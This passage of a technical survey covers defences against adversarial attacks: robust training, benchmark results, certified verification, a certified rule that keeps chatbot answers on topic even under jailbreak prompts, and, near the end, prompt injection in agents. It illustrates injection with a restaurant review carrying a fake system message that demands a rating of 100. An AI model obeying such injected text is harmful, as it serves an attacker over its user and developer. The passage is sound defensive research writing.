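Robust training changes the model itself, unlike signature checks and detectors. Developers repeatedly attack the model and train it on the attacked inputs, paired with the right answers. This shrinks the error set E, which supports premise 3, that the model is right on the inputs it receives.

### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the model weights, θ, that make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the loss under the worst change an attacker could make to each example:

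min over θ of the average over examples (x, y) of [max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. If the loss were close to zero even under the worst change, no attack within the budget could succeed on those examples. In practice, the trainer approximates the maximum with projected gradient descent. With a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255, one round of training goes as follows:

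1. Take a batch of training images and change every pixel value at random by up to 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8 from the original, move it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images, and adjust the weights to lower the loss: θ ← θ − η·∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y), where η is a small number.

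Suppose a pixel value is 120 and the random start moves it to 125. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first step takes it to 127 and the second to 129, which is over the limit, so the projection moves it back to 128.

Step 5 treats the attack as fixed, although new weights may make a different attack the worst one. A theorem by John Danskin shows that updating the weights this way still lowers the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the attack is the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but in practice the loss fell steadily. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the attack reached much the same loss every time. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

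The attack used in training has to be strong. Networks trained against the fast gradient sign method at large budgets learned to recognise that attack's narrow range of changes and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large enough. Some small networks trained against projected gradient descent put every image in the same class.

Each round takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, mainly because of the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this computation in forward passes, where one forward pass means running the network once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about 3 passes, one to get the answer and two to compute the gradient for the weights. The paper's robust version makes ten attack steps, each equivalent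 to 2 passes, runs the unaltered image once, and then updates the weights using both the attacked and the unaltered image, which takes 6. The total is 20 + 1 + 6 = 27, nine times the ordinary amount. By the same count, the seven-step version above takes 7 × 2 + 3 = 17, nearly six times the ordinary amount.

### Measuring robust accuracy

A model's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, and many designers chose weak ones. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four attacks with fixed settings:

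- Projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. The steps start at twice the budget and halve when too few of them raise the loss.
- The same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random trials and uses no gradients, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

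An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly to begin with and all four attacks fail.

The loss in the second attack takes the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. Defensive distillation had stopped older attacks by making the scores about 100 times larger, but multiplying every score by 100 would leave this ratio at 0.5.

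Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since a stronger attack might still find more errors.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack but ranks them by their accuracy under the strongest attack known for each one. The difference matters at the top of the list. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That model is an already robust network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. But an attack that approximated MeanSparse's gradient reduced the figure to 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, so the apparent gain came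 from a weakness in the test.

### From 44% to 74%

The table gives the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for models published each year, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The figures are from RobustBench and account for any stronger attacks. The table omits 2022, when no model beat the previous year's best.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary images | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|---|
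| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% | None |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | Extra photographs |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | Extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% | Extra photographs |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 300 million synthetic images |

An ordinary network on the same leaderboard classifies 94.8% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Robust training is therefore a large improvement, though the best model still fails on about a quarter of images under attack. The 2024 record, by Bartoldson and colleagues, still stood in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it in first place in June. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the lack of progress since then may be partly due to a lack of new entries.

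Progress is slower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench's best model has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and gets 75.22% of ordinary images right.

People would also make mistakes on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best model got wrong under attack. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, they estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer showed what their labels said. A change of 8/255 can be enough to make a tiny, blurry horse look like another animal. Without those 727 images, the model's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

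The 90% figure comes from only three colleagues, and the attacks targeted the network, so it does not measure how well people withstand attacks aimed at them. The invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark, because a model that agreed with human judgement on every image would score below 100%.

### Whether larger models close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of model and dataset to predict how robustness grows with scale. One of their formulas for the loss under attack is

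L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. (E here is a number, not the error set.) Larger models and more data shrink the first two terms, but E remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, about the same as the human estimate.

Getting there with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is nearly a billion times the computation used for the team's record model, which took a little over 10²¹ calculations. Better methods can reduce the computation needed. By training a smaller network on more images, the team beat the previous record by about a percentage point with the same computation and less than a third of the weights.

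Using more data or a larger model without robust training helps less. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data cut the attack success rate by 3.2%, and a model ten times as large cut it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images resisted attacks better than others trained on far more images.

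Results for language models are more encouraging about how much computation defence requires. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on robust training for small language models used as classifiers. The computation needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is model size. A model ten times as large therefore needed 10^0.60 ≈ 4 times as much computation for its defence, a smaller increase than for its original training. The 95% interval for the exponent is wide, at 0.42 to 0.78, which corresponds to between 2.6 and 6 times as much computation. Attackers can also use more computation, and Canale reports that the study behind the data found attacks improving faster with scale than robust training did.

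A defender can also let the model use more computation when it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can make models that process both text and images considerably more robust, but only if their training has prepared them to apply security rules to attacked inputs. Extra computation that improved answers to ordinary inputs did not necessarily help when the inputs were attacked.

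### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one because it has to separate whole boxes of possible changes around the training images, rather than only the images themselves. Mądry and colleagues measured the resulting drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the same wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after robust training.

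Bunzel compared all 186 models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images. The first comparison uses only the 90 robust models for which an ordinary model of the same design had a published score.

| Images and budget | Compared with the same design | Compared with the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −7.9 points | −12.0 points |
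| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −4.0 points | −7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −14.0 points | −29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −8.5 points | −17.9 points |

These averages include many old models, and newer ones lose less accuracy. But the best standard CIFAR-10 model is right on 99.5% of ordinary photographs, compared with 93.7% for the model that holds the record for robustness. Part of this difference comes from the models' designs rather than from robust training, but a company that chose the robust model would have to accept the full loss in accuracy.

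### Changes the model was not trained on

The trainer has to choose a norm and a budget in advance. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Their tests included attacks limited in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker turn 12 colour values from fully off to fully on, a far larger change to each value than the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They then trained the network for three more passes through the data, alternating between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks.

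| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy after ℓ∞ training | Accuracy after the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 82.7% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.8% | 68.1% |
| ℓ1, 12 | 7.7% | 48.7% |
| Whichever of the three works | 7.7% | 42.2% |

The original network had almost no defence against an attacker who could choose the norm. The extra training fixed most of this weakness with little downside, and also improved resistance to ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in that training. However, it worked because the trainers knew which other norm the attacker might choose.

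Many changes to an input do not fit any of these norms. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types on models trained to resist attack. Training against elastic attacks, which warp the image, protected poorly against the other types and sometimes made the model more vulnerable to them. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced four new attacks and found that existing defences gave "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". More recently, Zimmerli and colleagues found that further training on adversarial examples helped a standard network cope with changes in structure but not in colour.

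### An upload service and a sensor network

A website might let anyone upload pictures and use a model to screen out banned content. Most people's phones do not sign photographs, and many legitimate uploads are screenshots or edited pictures. If the site accepted only signed images from trusted cameras, it would exclude most of its users, so premise 4 would fail. Limits on repeated queries can slow attackers down, but the main protection has to come from the model.

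Robust training suits this case fairly well because the site can keep its model secret. An attacker then has to prepare images on a different model and hope they also work on the site's. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, attacks prepared on an ordinary version of the network reduced the robust network's accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Attacks prepared on a second robust network reduced it to 64.2%, compared with 45.8% under direct attack. Zhang and colleagues showed on commercial vision-language models that transferred attacks are a practical threat. They point out that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent these attacks, because the model follows its rules but interprets the picture wrongly.

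Whether robust training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the site could choose between an ordinary model and a robust one, each as accurate as the best of its kind on CIFAR-10. The ordinary model gets 99.5% of ordinary images right and 0% under attack, while the robust model gets 93.7% and 73.7%. If every mistake is equally harmful, the robust model makes fewer mistakes only when attacks are more than about 7% of uploads. If missing an attack is 100 times as harmful as any other mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, or one upload in 1,270. The site could also combine an ordinary and a robust network. One such combination on RobustBench gets 95.2% of ordinary images right and 69.7% under attack.

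Even then, someone uploading banned pictures is not limited to changes of 8/255 and can crop, mirror or cover part of an image. The published figures don't measure how the model would perform on such images. The site can also train the model on these kinds of changes, but only on those its staff anticipate.

A water company that uses a model to detect burst pipes from its own pressure sensors is in the opposite position. It knows every legitimate source, so it can install keys in the sensors and refuse unsigned readings without excluding any of them. Robust training would do little against an intruder who replaced today's readings with a recording from a quiet day, because the model would correctly classify the recording as showing no burst. Shrinking E cannot prevent an attack that doesn't depend on model error, but having the sensors sign each reading together with a counter and the time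 would prevent this one.

Robust training becomes useful here if someone can tamper with a few sensors before those sensors sign their readings. The company could then train its model on readings in which any three of the 200 sensors are false, an ℓ0 budget that matches what the attacker can do. It would still have to weigh this protection against lower accuracy on ordinary readings, which means more false alarms or missed leaks.

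### A repair or a patch

Robust training may teach a model to withstand the changes it saw in training without fixing the fault that makes it vulnerable. The drop to 7.7% under ℓ1 attacks is consistent with this, as are the findings of Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned a probability above 90% to a class such as "cat". They repeated this many times and measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10 or 20. The network therefore classifies as cats a vast number of images that no person would, and almost any picture lies close to one of them.

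Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of images, but even the most robust accepted far more than people would. This matters for admission rules because an attacker who can submit anything does not need to start from a real photograph. The correlation does not prove that accepting these extra images causes adversarial examples, though Salvatore and colleagues give a simplified geometric model in which it does.

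Robust training can also be read as the empirical defence that has best survived adaptive attacks. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under attack in 2017, and after years of better attacks RobustBench gives 44.0% for their method. Most of the defences broken in 2018 and 2020 lost nearly all their claimed protection. There is also some evidence that robust training addresses part of the underlying vulnerability. Of the 727 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, 39% led most of the people shown them to the same wrong answer as the network, which suggests that the network had learned to rely on some of the same features as people do.

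Adversarial training does protect a model, but so far it has done so reliably only against changes close to those used in training. A published robust accuracy is good evidence about attacks within the stated norm and budget, though a stronger attack within those limits could still lower the figure. It is weak evidence about attackers who ignore the budget, as most of those in Gilmer and colleagues' survey of real cases would.

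## Proving that no attack exists within a region

A certificate rules out stronger attacks altogether, but only for a limited set of inputs. For a model f, an input x₀ and a perturbation budget ε, it is a proof that

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

No attack within the budget can then change the answer, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The proof shows only that the model's answer stays the same throughout the region. That answer may be wrong at x₀, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. If ε is large, the original label may no longer be correct for some inputs in the region. The proof also does not cover inputs outside the region.

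### Bounding a small network by hand

The simplest way to produce a certificate is interval bound propagation. It replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit, and carries the limits from one layer to the next. Take a network with two inputs and one neuron, which approves an input when the score s is positive:

h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), s = h − 0.3.

For the input (0.6, 0.4), the neuron's output is 0.8 and the score is 0.5. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

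1. x₁ now lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. 2x₁ − x₂ is lowest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The highest value is 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1.
3. Both limits are positive, so max(0, ·) leaves them alone.
4. Subtracting 0.3 puts the score between 0.2 and 0.8.

The score is positive throughout the region, so the approval is certified. With a budget of 0.2, the lower limit on the score falls to −0.1, so the approval can't be certified. In this case an attack does exist, because the input (0.4, 0.6) has a score of exactly −0.1.

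With more neurons, the limits can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both compute max(0, x₁), and the score is the first minus the second plus 0.15, so it is always 0.15. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, interval bound propagation combines the lowest value of the first neuron with the highest value of the second, and gets a lower limit of 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.15 = −0.05. Because it ignores that both neurons receive the same x₁, it fails to certify an answer that no attack can change. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns of such mistakes, but says this family of methods works well in practice.

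Splitting the region gives tighter limits. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the lower limit is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.05. The limit is the same between 0.6 and 0.7, so the answer is certified for the whole region. Branch-and-bound verifiers keep splitting, either on the inputs or on whether a neuron's output is zero, until they find a proof or a counterexample. In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles with every neuron. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking such properties is NP-complete for networks built from max(0, ·) neurons.

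Developers can also train a network so that it is easier to certify. Robust training uses only the attacks it can find, while certified training minimises an upper limit on the worst-case loss. An early example is the work of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, on networks with one hidden layer. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient at a single point, but they bounded the gradient over the whole region. If m(x) is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, then for any x′ within the budget

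m(x′) ≤ m(x) + ε × (largest value of ‖∇m‖₁ anywhere in the region).

An attack can succeed only if it makes the network score a wrong class above the correct one. Computing exactly the largest margin by which any allowed attack could do this is too hard, so "Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples" computes an upper bound on that margin instead. The paper's network misclassified 4.2% of ordinary MNIST digits, and the paper used the bound to prove that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%.

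### A vote among noisy copies

Methods that follow limits through every layer become slow and loose on large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f and build a second one, g, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, then no change to the input smaller than

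R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

in the ℓ2 norm can alter g's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p.

Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16.

The proof considers the worst possible f. Of all the classifiers that give the top class to 99% of noisy copies of x, the one most vulnerable to a particular change has a flat boundary at right angles to that change. Since 99% of the noisy copies fall on the same side as x, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.16. Moving the input 0.5 towards the boundary cuts the top class's share of the vote to 91%, moving it 1.0 cuts the share to 63%, and moving it 1.16 ties the vote. The formula cannot be improved without knowing more about f, because a classifier with this flat boundary would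 produce the same vote at x.

A radius of 1.16 sounds generous for pixel values between 0 and 1, but the ℓ2 norm adds up changes across the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Spread evenly, the budget allows each one to change by

1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.0030,

or about 0.76 of one step on the 256-level brightness scale.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same answer, the estimate would be only 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100, but the system gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close.

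| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy of the same model on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise extends the certified radius but hides more of the picture, so the figures in both columns fall. An attacker can also exploit the system's option to abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, which makes the system abstain without giving a wrong answer.

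### How far verification has come

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which gives every tool the same networks, properties and time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and the 2026 competition had thirteen. α,β-CROWN won both times. It combines branch and bound with limits that are linear functions of the inputs instead of plain numbers, so the shared x₁ would cancel out in the example with two identical neurons. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second in 2026. It settled 3,108 cases, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN.

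Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, also give certified accuracies for newly trained image classifiers, whose developer describes them as state of the art. The table shows the best classifier for each ℓ∞ budget. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and budget | Accuracy on ordinary images | Certified accuracy | Still undecided after 1,000 seconds |
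|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 8/255, the best robustly trained network correctly classifies 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 73.7% under the strongest known attacks. The certified network is easy to check but far less accurate on both measures. Faster verification wouldn't close the gap, because even if every undecided image turned out to be safe, its certified accuracy would rise only to 36.8%. The robustly trained network is probably much more robust, but nobody has proved it. Certified accuracy has also improved slowly, since the best figure in Tramèr's 2022 comparison was already 33%.

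Network size also limits what can be proved. The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 test cases allow only a single pixel to change. On two CIFAR-100 networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 cases, found counterexamples in 33 and left 40 unresolved. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest images. The competition's two vision transformers, the kind of network behind many current image models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

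A proof can also fail to match the network that runs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an input very close to a boundary may get a different answer when the network runs. The 2026 organisers tightened their rules for this reason, and a counterexample now disproves another tool's claim only if it works on the running network with no tolerance. Verifiers also have bugs, and the organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

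### What keeps the attacker inside the region

All these certificates rely on the attacker staying inside the certified region, but nothing in them ensures this.

An attacker can exceed the smoothed classifier's certified radius of 1.16 with a small sticker. A black sticker on a white part of the scene, covering 20 by 20 pixels in the photograph (less than 1% of the picture), changes 1,200 colour values from 1 to 0. That is an ℓ2 distance of √1,200 ≈ 34.6, about 30 times the certified radius. The guarantee is still true, but it doesn't cover this change, and an attacker has no reason to stay within the radius.

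In terms of the three sets, an attack needs an input in the error set E, the attacker's reach R and the admissible set A. Let C be the inputs on which a proof guarantees the right answer, so that C and E do not overlap. The attack is then impossible if

R ∩ A ⊆ C,

meaning that every input the attacker can deliver and the system will admit lies in the certified region. Most papers on certified defences simply assume this when they fix a budget. An admission rule can make it true, by refusing everything outside C.

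A perturbation budget is hard to enforce. Checking that an image is within 8/255 of the original requires the original, and a system that had a trustworthy copy would use that instead. Admitting only images close to one in a library of certified photographs would exclude nearly all legitimate inputs, because a new photograph of almost anything will differ from every stored one by more than eight brightness steps in at least one pixel. The model would also be unnecessary, since the library would already contain the answers.

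Another option is to compute a certified radius around each incoming image, within which the classifier's answer cannot change, and refuse the image if the radius is too small. If an attacker made the image by changing an ordinary photograph by less than this radius, the classifier must give both the same answer. But an image that was changed more than that, or drawn from scratch, may also have a large certified radius around a wrong answer, because the check only measures how stable the answer is near the received image, regardless of how that image was made.

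A budget is much easier to enforce when it limits which inputs the attacker controls. Suppose an intruder can tamper with three of the water company's 200 pressure sensors, and signatures prevent changes to the other 197 readings on the way to the model. If the model's score is a weighted sum of the readings, each scaled to between 0 and 1, three false readings can move the score by at most the sum of the three largest absolute weights. When the score is further than that from the decision threshold, the answer is certified. The certificate depends on the signatures protecting the other readings and on the intruder being limited to three sensors.

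### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The premise is easiest to supply when the certified region is a set of plain ranges. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the standard example. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft hardware, and explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice determine which network runs. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs:

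| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | −π to π radians |
| Heading of the other aircraft, relative to one's own | −π to π radians |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

The network scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the one with the lowest score.

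Earlier checks had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead proved properties over whole ranges of inputs. One property concerns an aircraft approaching head-on. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and heading towards one's own, and both are flying at nearly 1,000 feet per second or more. They proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied, in about eight hours in total.

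Katz and colleagues disproved one property by finding an input on which a network that had previously advised a weak left turn gave advice the property ruled out. The network's advice differed from the original table, and they reported that the developers would retrain the network. Their program ran out of time checking that one of the networks never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, a property that covers the entire range of all five inputs. By 2026, three tools in the competition had settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds for each, proving 139 and refuting 47.

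The admission rule for a collision-avoidance network like this consists of a few comparisons. It rejects a speed of 3,000 feet per second or a negative distance, and every input that passes is inside the region the proofs cover. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing the original inputs or guessing how much an attacker would change them. The network will not advise "clear of conflict" for the head-on approach covered by the proofs, whoever supplied the numbers.

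An attacker can still supply false numbers, such as ones that describe a distant aircraft when a near one is approaching. The range check and the proof therefore cover premise 3, but premise 2 needs a separate safeguard. The ten properties also don't guarantee that the advice is always right. They rule out only particular kinds of bad advice in particular situations, and for many inputs they allow several answers.

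### Why this does not carry over to camera images

A range check on pixel values excludes no images, because every image file has pixel values between 0 and 255. A proof would therefore have to cover all 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

Better verifiers would not be enough, because someone also has to specify what to prove. For ACAS Xu, "an aircraft is straight ahead" is a range of values for two of the inputs, but no range of pixel values corresponds to "a pedestrian is straight ahead". Certificates for images therefore cover small regions around particular photographs that people have already labelled.

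Researchers have tried to recover a small input space by describing the scene instead of the pixels. One of the competition's benchmarks, LinearizeNN, comes from a system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The benchmark replaces the camera with a second network that generates a picture from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and the controller together form one network with four inputs, about as few as ACAS Xu has, and a verifier can prove properties over ranges of positions and headings.

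Such a proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. A real camera will record others, including pictures of a tarpaulin or a painted line that an attacker has left on the taxiway. An admission rule cannot easily exclude these, because it would have to determine whether the generator could have produced a given photograph. The proof is still useful evidence that the controller works in ordinary conditions.

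Another benchmark, MetaRoom, certifies that a classifier's answer stays the same when an indoor camera moves slightly, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. It uses images projected from a detailed three-dimensional scan. Guarantees for text classifiers are also narrow. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the smallest box that contains a sentence and a collection of its rewordings. A new rewording may fall outside the box and so lack a guarantee, just as robust encodings guarantee nothing beyond the permitted typos. Its designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen inputs for larger systems. This would be a certified admission rule, but only inside those boxes.

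### A bound for any prompt

A language model's prompts have no useful small region either. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for one by restricting the output instead. Their method, VALID, is for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions, that people might trick into going off topic. It uses a large, capable main model, L, and a small guide model, G, which is trained only on text about the permitted topic and never receives the user's prompt.

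When a prompt x arrives, L writes a response y of N tokens (words or pieces of words). The system then compares L(y|x), the probability that L gives this response to this prompt, with G(y), the probability that G would write it unprompted. It releases the response only if

log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN,

where k sets how strict the rule is. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all, after which the system declines to answer.

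The guarantee follows in two steps. On any one attempt, the system releases y with a probability of at most L(y|x), and it releases y only if L(y|x) is no more than 2^(kN)·G(y). Over T attempts, the probability of releasing y is therefore at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

This limit does not depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks nobody has written yet. If a jailbreak makes L very likely to produce an off-topic response, the ratio rises and the system rejects that response.

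Suppose a response has ten tokens and L gives each a probability of 0.1. G gives each token 0.05 if the response is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. The ratio of L's probability to G's is then 2 per token for the on-topic response and 10 for the off-topic one, and the base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 1 and 3.3. With k = 2, the system releases the on-topic response and rejects the off-topic one. With one attempt, no prompt can raise the chance of that off-topic response above 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴. The limit for the on-topic response is about 10⁻⁷, well above the 10⁻¹⁰ that L gives it, so the rule does not restrict it.

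Emde and colleagues tested a medical version, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the main model and a guide about a fortieth of its size. They used answers to general-knowledge questions as the off-topic responses. Limiting the probability of each off-topic response to 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of the on-topic test responses. On the medical benchmark PubMedQA, they also counted how many questions the model answered correctly without the rule rejecting the correct response.

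| Limit on each off-topic test response | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second. Such a service answers about 315 million requests a year, so even under constant attack a given off-topic response would appear about once in three years. Judging from the table, the resulting loss would be between 7 and 26 percentage points, probably nearer the upper end.

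The limit applies to each response separately. The chance of getting any off-topic response is the sum of the chances of every possible one, and there are too many for anyone to calculate it. The 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ figures cover only the responses in a finite test set. A low limit for every listed explanation of tax fraud is good evidence, but not proof, that other explanations are unlikely too.

The guide does not see the prompt, which protects it from jailbreaks but also means that it judges responses out of context. "Once a year" is a sensible answer from a tax chatbot to someone who asks how often to file a return, but the guide would also pass it as an answer to how often one should shower. A small guide may not distinguish a statement from its opposite, so a medical chatbot could give dangerous advice in ordinary medical language. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their method can probably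 keep a model on its subject but cannot make its answers on that subject safe.

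## Trusted sources for language models and agents

A medical chatbot only has to read what its user types, but an agent often has to read text written by strangers. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as an email account or a web browser. Someone who asks an agent to summarise the day's email wants it to read messages from people they have never met. A rule that refused all text without a trusted signature would stop the agent from doing this.

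Reading strangers' text is risky for a language model because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email all arrive as tokens in the same sequence, and the model has to work out from the wording which parts to obey. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in material that the model reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) gives a harmless example in which an application asks a model to rate restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. One review praises the risotto and then adds a line, written to look like a system message, that tells the model to output a rating of 100.

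Ordinary computers have a similar problem, because programs and data share the same memory. Processors address it by marking some regions of memory as data and not running anything stored there. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that current language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and recommends putting the checks outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this separation as an open research problem and asks whether it can be defined precisely. Most proposals therefore admit untrusted text and try to limit what it can do.

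### Signing the parts of a prompt

Peh's scheme attaches a signed label to each part of a prompt:

1. The application splits the prompt into segments, such as its own instructions and the customer's review.
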